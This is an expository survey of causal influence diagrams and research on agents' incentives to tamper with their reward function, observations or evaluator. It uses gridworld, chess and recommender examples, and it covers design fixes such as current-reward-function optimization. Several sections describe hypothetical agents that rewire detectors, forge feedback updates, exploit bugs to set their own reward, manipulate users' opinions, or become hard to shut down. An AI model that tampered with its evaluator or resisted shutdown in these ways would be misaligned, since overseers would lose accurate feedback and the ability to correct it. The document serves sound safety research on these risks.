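# Causal influence diagrams and an agent's incentives to tamper with its own evaluator

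## Agents, evaluators and how to read a causal influence diagram

Many artificial agents choose their actions based on a score. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a program or a person scores what happens, and the agent learns or plans to get high scores. An evaluator is whatever turns an outcome, an observation or a predicted outcome into the score. Designers hope that high scores go with doing the task well, but if the agent's actions can affect the evaluator, the agent may gain more by interfering with the scoring than by doing the task. A causal influence diagram is a graph of such a decision problem that shows which variables an action can affect and by what route. A designer can use it to check whether any route from the agent's actions to its score runs through the evaluator.

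Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a small example. An agent moves about a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area, so at each time step t the agent receives the reward

Rₜ = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

No one can tamper with a reward function that is only a formula. But a working system needs a detector to count the diamonds, such as a camera and a program that turns the picture into a number. Both are physical, so the agent could cover the lens or alter the program in a nearby computer's memory. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the implemented reward function, which actually computes the reward, from the intended reward function, which would reward the task the designers want done.

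An agent's actions can interfere with the score in four places:

- The reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug through which a player can run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable game-playing agent could in principle use it to write its own score.
- The feedback that trains the reward function. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often train them on human judgements. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to compose an update of its own.
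- The observations that the reward function reads. A self-driving car (again hypothetical) might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. The code is intact and its input is false.
- A concept inside the agent. Designers can compute the reward from the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are, which makes a picture taped to the lens less useful. But the score then depends on how the agent represents diamonds internally, and a change in that representation can change the score while every diamond stays where it was.

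Reward function tampering means interfering with the code or the feedback. Observation tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering, means interfering with the observations.

### Reward tampering and reward hacking

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" cover any case in which an agent obtains unintended reward, whereas "reward tampering" covers only inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. Suppose the detector counts lumps of glass as diamonds. An agent that pushes glass into the goal area is gaming the reward function, because it exploits the designers' mistake without interfering with the camera or the code. If it tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens, it is tampering. The designs that Everitt and colleagues study remove reasons to tamper, but they do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

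The line between gaming and reward tampering is not entirely clear. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper, but later describe observation tampering as a kind of gaming in which a falsified input produces the wrong reward. Their test for observation tampering is whether the agent has changed the relation between the task-relevant facts and the evaluator's input beyond its intended range. An agent that turns its head also changes that relation, but harmlessly. Their test for reward function tampering likewise refers to conditions the designers took for granted, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. Applying either test requires knowing what the designers intended, so nobody can identify tampering from the physics alone. Some writers use "wireheading" for this whole family of problems, while the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022)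 uses it only for an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function.

### Planners, world models and policies

A world model takes what the agent has seen and done so far, along with a proposed course of action, and gives probabilities for what will happen next. A planner uses a world model to predict where various courses of action would lead, scores the predictions, and takes the first step of the highest-scoring course of action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation where the agent may have to act. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score, and there may be several optimal policies.

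Many trained systems map inputs to actions without explicit planning, but the diagrams can still apply to them. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. On this view, if treating a system as an agent that maximises reward predicts its behaviour well, it does not matter whether anything inside the system corresponds to that reward. Their example is a policy whose parameters the developers have frozen after training. It receives no reward signal in use, but it still acts as if it were maximising its training reward. They acknowledge that the stance is less helpful for the mistakes of an imperfect system or for inputs designed by an adversary to confuse it.

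### The parts of a diagram

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where consultants used them to help people make hard choices. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented them to replace unwieldy decision trees. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s, while *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005) dates it to the late 1970s. Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs gave the arrows a precise causal meaning, under which an outside intervention on a variable can affect only what lies downstream of it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining Pearl's approach with game theory, in diagrams with several agents. Since *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), researchers have also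 used the diagrams to predict what a trained system has reason to do. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which a language-model agent draws up a diagram of its task and consults it before acting.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a causal influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph (a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which no route along the arrows returns to its start) with three kinds of node:

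- Decision nodes, which researchers usually draw as squares, stand for the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes, usually diamond-shaped, stand for what the agent maximises. Their values are real numbers, and the agent's goal is the highest expected sum.
- Chance nodes, usually round, stand for everything else. *Agent Incentives* calls them structure nodes.

An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually dotted, and stands for something the agent can observe before it chooses. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A directed path is a route from one node to another that follows the direction of the arrows.

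A simple diagram from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues has four nodes. A system recommends a calorie intake (the decision node) to improve a user's fitness (the utility node). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. Solid arrows run from physical activity to step count, from physical activity to fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. The only dotted arrow runs from step count to calorie intake.

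The graph fixes structure only. To calculate anything, one adds a probability distribution for each chance and utility node given its parents. Decision nodes get no distribution, because the policy supplies it: for a decision D with observed parents Pa(D), a policy π gives the probabilities π(d | pa(D)). With the policy in place every variable has a distribution, and the value of the policy is

V(π) = E[ sum of the utility nodes | π ].

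An optimal policy is one that maximises V.

### A three-step Markov decision process

The diamond grid is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. At each step, the agent acts, and the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the agent's action. With three time steps, the diagram has eight nodes.

S₁ is the initial layout of the agent, rocks and diamonds. The agent sees this layout and chooses a move, A₁. The layout and the move produce a new layout, S₂. The agent bases its next move, A₂, on S₂, and that leads to S₃. The detector scores each layout as it arises.

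| Node | Kind | Parents | What sets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | chance | none | a starting distribution |
| A₁ | decision | S₁, by an information link | the policy |
| S₂ | chance | S₁ and A₁ | the transition function T |
| A₂ | decision | S₂, by an information link | the policy |
| S₃ | chance | S₂ and A₂ | the transition function T |
| R₁, R₂, R₃ | utility | S₁, S₂ and S₃ respectively | the reward function |

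The probability of any particular course of events is then the product

P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · T(s₃ | s₂, a₂),

in which the agent controls only the two π terms. Its influence on reward runs along the directed paths. From the first move there is A₁ → S₂ → R₂, and also A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. A further path, A₁ → S₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, runs through the agent's own later choice. No path leads from either move to R₁, since the first layout is there before the agent does anything.

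This version assumes that the agent knows the transition and reward functions. If it does not know the reward function, the designer adds a chance node Θᴿ for the unknown part, with arrows to all the rewards but no information link to the moves. The designer also adds information links from earlier rewards to later moves, because those rewards carry information about Θᴿ. The definition in *Agent Incentives* forbids arrows out of utility nodes, but the 2019 paper allows them for cases like this one. If the agent sees only part of the grid, the information link to each move comes from an observation node Oₜ instead of the state.

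### What a missing arrow asserts

Leaving an arrow out of a diagram is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. If there is no arrow from S₁ to S₃, the first layout can affect the third only through the second layout or the agent's move. If there is no directed path from X to Y, changing X cannot change Y.

Drawing an arrow is a much weaker claim than leaving one out. According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), an arrow means that a causal mechanism is possible, not that one must exist, so Y may have an arrow from X without depending on it. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal (a reason to influence something as a means to reward) but can never establish one. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward to every state, the agent would gain nothing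 by rewriting it, even if it could and the diagram showed a path through it. The definition of an instrumental control incentive gives the exact conditions under which a path permits such a goal.

The three-step diagram has no node for the reward function, and so no arrow into it from the agent's actions. Drawing it this way assumes that the reward function cannot change. Everitt and colleagues, in the paper on safety frameworks, point out that this may be false, since the physical system that computes the reward is part of the world. They give the reward function its own node at each time step (Θ₁ᴿ, Θ₂ᴿ and so on), which adds the path A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → R₂. One can also treat the reward function as part of the state, in which case A₁ → S₂ → R₂ already includes this influence. But that path also includes the agent's legitimate influence on reward through pushing diamonds, so a coarse diagram can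 be accurate without helping anyone find tampering.

Missing arrows also show what an evaluator cannot see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers train it by marking its answers, using only the same reports. Sunshine affects each of these measurements, so it has an arrow to each one. No arrow runs from sunshine to the utility node, because the developers never observe sunshine and so cannot reward an answer for matching it.

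### Assumptions

A Markov decision process has discrete time steps, a definite state and action at each step, and a transition rule that stays the same throughout. Everitt and colleagues regard most of these assumptions as mild. Sufficiently short steps should approximate continuous time well enough, and for an agent acting in the real world, the state can be the state of the whole universe. The assumption of fixed channels for action and observation seems harder to justify. An agent that rewires its own sensors may change which arrows exist, and Everitt and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that influence diagrams handle such structural changes poorly compared with decision trees. A designer who foresees the change can often represent it with an extra variable, such as Θ₂ᴿ. The difficulty is worse for agents that are themselves part of their environment.

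The method also requires a known causal structure, which is probably its most demanding assumption when it is applied to tampering. Not knowing how strongly one variable affects another does little harm, because a hidden node can represent that uncertainty. A missing arrow is a more serious problem, and a game's designer would have left out a route to the score like the Super Mario bug. The 2019 paper suggests repeating the analysis on several plausible graphs when the structure is in doubt, but this helps only with routes that someone has thought of.

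The same paper assumes perfectly rational agents that reason causally about their choices. It justifies this assumption on the grounds that more capable systems come closer to rational behaviour, which therefore gives a clue to what they strive towards. But a rational agent can still have an incorrect world model. The designer's diagram shows the causal structure as it is, or as the designer believes it to be. The planner's diagram shows the structure in the planner's own model, which it uses to make choices. It may therefore overlook a real way to influence its score or pursue one that does not exist.

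## Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, its decision can change its expected utility through that variable.

Suppose an agent in the diamond grid has a single move. If it digs, it puts 1 diamond in the goal area and leaves the detector unchanged. If it rewires the detector, it puts 0 diamonds in the goal area, and the detector reads 10 from then on, whatever the area contains. The "present detector" is the detector before the move, and the "future detector" is the detector after it. Two planners face this choice. The first maximises the future detector's reading. The second predicts what the goal area will contain after the move and scores that prediction with the present detector, a design called current-reward-function optimization.

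| | Dig | Rewire |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the goal area | 1 | 0 |
| Future detector | counts diamonds | always reads 10 |
| First planner's score | 1 | 10 |
| Second planner's score | 1 | 0 |

The first planner rewires (10 against 1) and the second digs (1 against 0).

### Structural causal influence models

The first planner seems to rewire because of the effect on the detector. Making that precise requires comparing the actual outcome with one that neither action produces, in which the agent rewires but the detector ends up as if the agent had dug. Conditional probabilities are not enough for this comparison, because they give the chance that a lock jams after each action but do not determine whether the same lock would have jammed in both cases.

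In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues therefore use a structural causal influence model, which keeps chance apart from everything else. It has four parts:

- a causal influence diagram, in which each variable has finitely many possible values;
- an exogenous variable for each node, which stands for the factors that the diagram leaves out;
- a structural function for each node except the decision, which fixes the node's value from its parents and its exogenous variable;
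- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

A setting, written ε, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. The setting and the policy together determine the value of every variable, so for a given policy the only uncertainty is about which setting is actual. The decision also has an exogenous variable, which lets a policy choose at random.

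In the example, let D be the decision, N the number of diamonds in the goal area afterwards, Θ₁ the present detector and Θ₂ the future detector. Θ₁ counts diamonds correctly. The remaining structural functions are

N = 1 if D = dig, and 0 if D = rewire;

Θ₂ = Θ₁ if D = dig, and "always 10" if D = rewire;

U = Θ₂(N) for the first planner, and U = Θ₁(N) for the second.

Both diagrams have arrows from D to N and to Θ₂, from Θ₁ to Θ₂, and from N to U. They differ in one arrow, which runs to the planner's utility from the future detector in the first planner's diagram and from the present detector in the second's.

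### The definition

Write X_d for the value that a variable X would take if the agent made decision d. The nested counterfactual U_{X_d} is the utility that results when X has that value, while the decision itself and all its other effects stay as they are under the agent's policy. In a setting ε,

U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε).

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which may affect students' test results both directly and through attendance. If the lecture is not online, the nested counterfactual is the test result students would get if they had no online lecture but attended as though they had one.

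Everitt and colleagues then define the incentive for a decision context pa(D), which is a particular set of values for whatever the agent observes before it chooses. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in that context if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[ U_{X_d} | pa(D), π* ] ≠ E[ U | pa(D), π* ],

where U is the sum of the utility nodes. In words, keep the agent's optimal policy and replace only X, giving it the value it would have had under d. If expected utility changes, then the decision's influence on X matters to the agent. Statisticians call this kind of difference a natural indirect effect, meaning the effect that one variable has on another by way of a third.

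*Agent Incentives* does not specify which decision d its definition refers to. The earlier paper by Carey and colleagues, which uses the shorter name "control incentive", is more explicit. It requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision d in some context that occurs with positive probability.

The first planner's only optimal policy is to rewire. If it rewires but the future detector stays as it would be under "dig", the detector still works and reads 0, because the goal area contains no diamonds. The score falls from 10 to 0, so the first planner has an instrumental control incentive on the future detector. The same replacement doesn't change the second planner's score. That planner digs, and the present detector gives the prediction a score of 1 whatever the state of the future detector.

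The second planner has an instrumental control incentive on the diamonds, because its score drops from 1 to 0 if the diamond count is held at what it would be under "rewire". The first planner has none, because after it rewires, the detector reads 10 whether or not a diamond is in the goal area. An instrumental control incentive is therefore not a fault in itself, since the designers want one on the diamonds. They want none on the detector, and only the second planner meets both conditions.

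### The graphical test

To calculate these incentives one needs the structural functions, which designers of a real system rarely know. Everitt and colleagues prove a test that uses the diagram alone. A diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X:

D → … → X → … → U.

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it.

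The "only if" half is soundness, meaning that there is no incentive unless a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node. The proof uses the fact that without such a path, either D has no path to X or X has no path to any utility node.

1. If D has no path to X, the decision cannot affect X. Then X_d(ε) = X(ε) in every setting, and replacing X by X_d changes nothing.
2. If X has no path to a utility node, no change to X affects utility, so replacing X by X_d again leaves utility as it was.

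In both cases, U_{X_d}(ε) = U(ε) for every setting ε, so the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive. This holds for any policy, because the argument does not depend on the policy being optimal.

The "if" half, completeness, means that wherever there is a path, some model with that diagram has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues construct such a model, in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others are set to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, with utility 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under the choice 0, utility would fall to 0. Any rule that used only the diagram and ruled out more variables than this test would therefore miss an incentive in some model.

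A path can exist in the diagram without carrying an incentive. The first planner's diagram contains the path D → N → U, but with this model's numbers the planner has no incentive to control the number of diamonds. It would have one if the rewired detector read, for instance, ten times the number of diamonds plus 10.

A designer can use the test to look for a change of objective that removes a path. Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions, perhaps because emotional users are easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still influence the user's opinions, but the resulting opinions no longer affect the system's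 utility. The system still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it recommends posts that the user would like.

This works only if the prediction leaves out the change in opinion. A model trained on long sessions might learn how earlier posts alter the response to later ones, and a reward based on its predictions would then favour manipulation. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks on each post as if the user saw it alone. Carey and colleagues use the same example to warn more generally that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

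### Value of control

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting it directly. In the formal definition the agent chooses a new structural function g for X along with its policy, and X has value of control if

max over π of E[ U | π ] < max over π and g of E[ U_g | π ].

Everitt and colleagues (2019) say an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it would gain from a change in that variable. Carey and colleagues object that this includes changes the agent cannot cause. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could cause it.

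The second planner would also gain from controlling its present detector. If it could make that detector read 10 for everything, its score would rise from 1 to 10, so the value of control is 9. But the present detector does its scoring before the agent moves, and no path leads from the decision to the detector, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive there. A designer who looked only at value of control would conclude that this planner is as dangerous as the first.

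The first planner, conversely, has an instrumental control incentive on the future detector, but controlling that detector is worth nothing to it in this model, since rewiring already puts the detector into the better of its two states. Within a particular model, then, a variable can have either property without the other. But any variable that passes the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the test for value of control, which requires a directed path from the variable to a utility node after deleting the information links that an optimal policy can ignore. Such a variable lies downstream of the decision, so its path to utility cannot pass back through the decision and uses none of the deleted links.

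### Value of information and response incentives

Control concerns what the agent can change. Two related concepts concern what it can learn and what it reacts to.

A variable has value of information if observing it before choosing raises the maximum expected utility the agent can achieve. The concept applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since an agent cannot base a choice on a result of that choice. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some outside change to the variable would change the agent's decision in some setting.

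To see the difference, suppose that a lock protects the detector with probability 1/2 and that rewiring fails when it does. A failed attempt yields no diamonds and leaves the detector intact, so it reads 0. If the first planner cannot see whether the lock is shut, rewiring has an expected score of 5 and digging a score of 1, so it tries to rewire. If it can look first, it rewires when the lock is open and digs when the lock is shut, for an expected score of

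½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5.

Seeing the lock is worth 0.5. Without an information link from the lock to the decision, the lock has value of information but no response incentive, because the planner cannot react to something it does not see. With the link, the lock has both. If the direct view is replaced by a warning light that is on exactly when the lock is shut, the planner still responds to the lock through the light, but it would learn nothing new from seeing the lock itself. In this model, the lock therefore has a response incentive but no value of information. The planner has no instrumental control incentive on the lock in any of these versions, because its move does not affect whether the lock is shut.

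The second planner digs either way, so information about the lock is useless to it. Therefore, if a designer finds that an agent would benefit from knowing how well its evaluator is protected, the designer has some evidence of how the agent would use that knowledge.

Everitt and colleagues give graphical tests for value of information and response incentives. Both tests use d-separation, a rule that determines whether one variable can carry information about another once some variables are known. Information passes along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the variable in the middle is known. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if that effect, or something downstream of it, is known. A diagram admits value of information for X if X can carry information about a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else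 the agent observes. It admits a response incentive on X if a directed path leads from X to the decision without using an information link from an observation that fails the first test.

A response incentive can be desirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, where designers want the system to respond when someone presses it. Removing all incentives would remove this one too.

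### Side effects

An agent can change a variable without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose digging throws up dust that ruins the detector's lens. The second planner still digs, so every optimal policy now ruins the future detector. But the future detector has no path to the planner's utility, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces a separate concept for such cases, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence is a means to utility or only a side effect.

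The second planner has no reason to attack the future detector or to avoid damaging it, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to keep an evaluator working. If protecting the lens meant giving up even a small fraction of a diamond, the planner would leave the lens unprotected.

Indifference can have a similar result. If digging also yielded 0 diamonds, the second planner would score 0 with either move, so rewiring would be one of its optimal policies. The absence of an incentive means that the planner gains nothing through the detector, but it does not determine how the planner breaks ties.

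### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines when an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

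In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes of some variables Y if there is an alternative policy π′ with

E[ U | π ] ≤ E[ U, with Y as it would be under π | π′ ],

and no smaller set of variables would do. The full definition also covers outcomes that belong to a larger set of this kind, since an agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. It also fixes the variables only in certain settings, because an agent does not intend an outcome in a setting where it would have come about anyway.

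The first planner intends to alter the detector, because if the detector also read 10 after digging, digging would score 10 too and the planner would have no reason to prefer rewiring. The test for an instrumental control incentive uses the opposite substitution, keeping the planner's actual policy but giving the detector the state it would have had under the alternative.

Both substitutions pick out the detector here, but they can give different results. Suppose that rewiring uses one unit of power, digging uses none, and the first planner's utility is the detector's reading minus the power used. Rewiring now scores 9 and digging 1, so the planner still rewires. If it rewired but power use stayed at its level under digging, the score would rise from 9 to 10. The two sides of the definition differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on power use. But the planner does not intend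 to use power, because if digging were also certain to use one unit, it would score 0, which gives the planner no reason to dig. The definition of the incentive requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers variables whose change the agent would rather have avoided. Ward and colleagues say informally that such an incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable, while intention concerns the agent's reasons for its policy.

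An agent can also intend to alter its detector without having an instrumental control incentive on it. Suppose digging yields 10 diamonds, while waiting yields 0 and leaves the detector alone. The first planner now scores 10 whether it digs or rewires the detector. If it digs, replacing the detector with the rewired one leaves its score at 10, so the condition fails for one of the optimal policies and there is no instrumental control incentive on the detector. But if the planner rewires, it intends to alter the detector by Ward and colleagues' definition, provided waiting counts among its alternatives. This is because waiting would have scored 0 with the original detector, but would have been as good as rewiring with a detector that always reads 10.

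Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because in his model of the situation the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. Assessing intention therefore starts with the planner's diagram. If the planner's diagram has no path from its decision through the detector to its score, the planner cannot intend to alter the detector, even if the designer's diagram has such a path. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical test for intention is the same as the one for instrumental control incentives, so a missing path rules out both.

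### Strength, and arrows that must be causal

The test does not show how strong an incentive is, a limitation that Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the rewired detector read 1.01 instead of 10, the first planner would still rewire and still have the incentive, for an advantage of 0.01. An imperfect learner might never notice the difference. Even with the full model, the gap between the two sides of the definition does not measure what the agent gains by tampering. In the original example that gap is 10, because the score falls from 10 to 0 when the detector is held as it would be under digging. But the planner gains only 9 by rewiring instead of digging, and that gain determines how large a penalty would deter it.

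The test also requires the arrows to be causally correct, which a diagram's predictions alone can't guarantee. Because the future detector's state depends entirely on the agent's move, a designer could replace the arrow from the future detector to the first planner's score with an arrow from the decision to the score. With suitable probabilities, the new diagram predicts exactly the same outcomes for every policy. But it has no path through the future detector, so the test finds no incentive to control the detector. Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams with this structure to argue that the weaker causal conditions in earlier work on influence diagrams are not enough. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, also reports that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. In practice, a designer can't tell which diagram is causally correct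 by observing which scores follow which moves. Someone has to know how the detector works, or change it independently of the agent's move and see how the score responds.

### More than one decision

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but most agents act many times. An analyst can still apply it by treating the choice of a whole policy as the single decision. Everitt and colleagues regard the one-decision setting as adequate for supervised learning and for the choice of a policy in a Markov decision process. However, such a diagram does not separate what the agent gains by influencing a variable early from what it gains by influencing it late.

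Another approach, which Everitt and colleagues credit to earlier work by Ross Shachter, is to fix the rules the agent will follow at its later decisions. Those decisions then behave like chance nodes, and only the first decision is left to analyse. Soundness still holds because its proof works for any policy. If no path runs from the first decision through X to a utility node, the first decision cannot change utility through X, whatever rules the agent follows later.

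But the paths to check now include those that run through later decisions. When the second planner moves once, it has no incentive to control the future detector. If it moves twice and the future detector governs its second move, a new path leads from that detector through the second move to the diamonds. The result in the two-step version of the example depends on whether the planner takes this path into account.

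With several decisions, the path criterion is no longer complete, so a path from a decision through X to utility does not guarantee that some model with that diagram has an instrumental control incentive on X. Suppose the only arrows are D₁ → X → D₂ → U, and the agent observes X before its second decision. Utility depends only on the second decision, so some optimal policy always makes the best second choice and ignores X. Under that policy X makes no difference, and the definition requires a difference under every optimal policy. No model with this diagram therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X, and a better criterion could rule it out from the diagram alone.

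For problems with several decisions, later work has made more progress on information than on control. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues announced a second part of their paper that would extend their criteria to several actions and agents, and noted that Lauritzen and Nilsson had already shown how to rule out useless observations with several decisions. *Agent Incentives* cites a 2020 paper by Lee and Bareinboim for a criterion for which observations matter in that setting. Carey goes further with what he calls insoluble problems, in which, roughly, the agent cannot work out its decisions one at a time in any order. He shows that in many diagrams where the strongest existing criterion cannot prove an observation useless, the observation can be useful, and he describes this result as a step toward a complete criterion. For instrumental control incentives he claims completeness only with a single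 decision, and Ward and colleagues leave extending their results on intention to future work.

The analysis is harder when other agents are involved. If a path from the decision to the score runs through a human supervisor's choice, one can fix the supervisor's rule of behaviour and still apply the soundness argument. This accounts for how the supervisor responds to what they observe, but not for a supervisor who changes their rule after learning what kind of policy the agent follows, because the diagram has no arrow from the agent's policy to the supervisor's rule. Anyone who relies on a missing path in such a case has to argue separately that the supervisor's rule would stay the same.

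## Changing the implemented reward function

A reward function that runs on a physical computer can change while the agent is at work. Its users may correct it, a fault may damage it, or the agent may rewrite it. In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues model such changes by adding two kinds of node to the three-step diagram:

- The intended parameter, Θ∗ᴿ, stands for the intended reward function and stays the same throughout.
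- The implemented parameters, Θ₁ᴿ, Θ₂ᴿ and so on, stand for the implemented reward function at each time step.

A parameter is whatever turns a general scoring formula R into one particular reward function, such as the number of points per diamond. At time t the agent receives the observed reward

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜᴿ),

while the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗ᴿ). The implemented parameter changes from one step to the next with the probabilities

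P(Θₜ₊₁ᴿ | Θₜᴿ, Θ∗ᴿ, Sₜ, Aₜ).

The agent's action appears here because the agent may be able to alter the implemented reward function. The intended parameter also appears because users who know what they want may correct the function, often by giving feedback that trains it.

The agent's first move can now affect reward through the layout of the grid and also through the reward function, along the paths A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → R₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ → Θ₃ᴿ → R₃. The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the layout, but a standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises observed reward by any path. Everitt and colleagues conclude in their Claim 1 that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function.

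Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a stronger result for an agent that can give itself any utility function at any time. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the agent's utility function to 1 in every situation. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future counts for less by a factor γ, so no plan can score more than

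1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If the agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, it reaches this maximum by sending the command at once, however badly it plays afterwards. Everitt and colleagues call an agent with this objective "hedonistic". In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its new scores, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it would not care whether anyone shut it down.

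### Rocks and diamonds with a changeable reward function

The reward tampering paper adds three special tiles to the diamond grid. Two of them control the reward function, which is now

Rₜ = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

where d and r are each either +1 or −1. When the agent stands on the diamond tile, d changes sign, and when it stands on the rock tile, r changes sign. The third special tile is the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets the function to its intended form, with d = +1 and r = −1. At the start the function is wrong and rewards rocks instead of diamonds, so d = −1 and r = +1.

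An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It doesn't need to avoid the user, because it can flip the rock parameter after the user has corrected the function. Once the goal area holds one rock and one diamond, the agent receives 2 at every step, while the intended reward is 0.

### What makes a change count as tampering

Visiting the user and standing on the rock tile both change the reward function along the path A₁ → Θ₂ᴿ, so the diagram cannot show which is a correction and which is tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the two by listing conditions under which the users expect the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of the conditions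 to fail. In the gridworld, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter tiles.

By this definition, an agent can tamper with its reward function by keeping it unchanged. For example, if the agent takes a detour around the user, the function stays wrong because the agent broke a condition that the user relied on.

The definition also requires someone to say which part of the world is the reward function. If d and r are ordinary parts of the state, standing on a parameter tile is another way to earn reward, and nothing marks it as tampering. Similarly, if a designer leaves a condition off the list, a breach of it will count as legitimate in the analysis.

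### Scoring the future with the present reward function

Designers could try to put the reward function out of the agent's reach through isolation or encryption, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect these methods to keep working as agents become more capable. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, similarly expects an intelligent system to treat barriers around its own code as problems to solve. Designers could also penalise every change an agent makes to itself, but this would rule out harmless ones, such as a rewrite that makes the same program run faster.

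Current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent scores predicted states with its present reward function, changes the agent's objective instead. If the last time step is m, a standard agent at time k maximises

E[ R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁ᴿ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘᴿ) ],

while a current-reward-function agent maximises

E[ R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖᴿ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖᴿ) ].

Only the parameter differs, and the value of Θₖᴿ is already fixed when the agent chooses Aₖ. In the chess example, the agent would predict that it would lose games after sending the command, and its current utility function gives lost games a low score.

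The agent must be able to apply its reward function to hypothetical states. Everitt and colleagues note in their paper on safety frameworks that this is easiest when the agent knows the reward function's parameter.

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function. The program contains a formal description of its own hardware and code, and it searches for proofs about possible rewrites. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so immediately would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. The proof must use the program's current utility function, so the scores that a new utility function would give later cannot justify adopting it. The program therefore has to pass over any improvement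 whose value it cannot prove.

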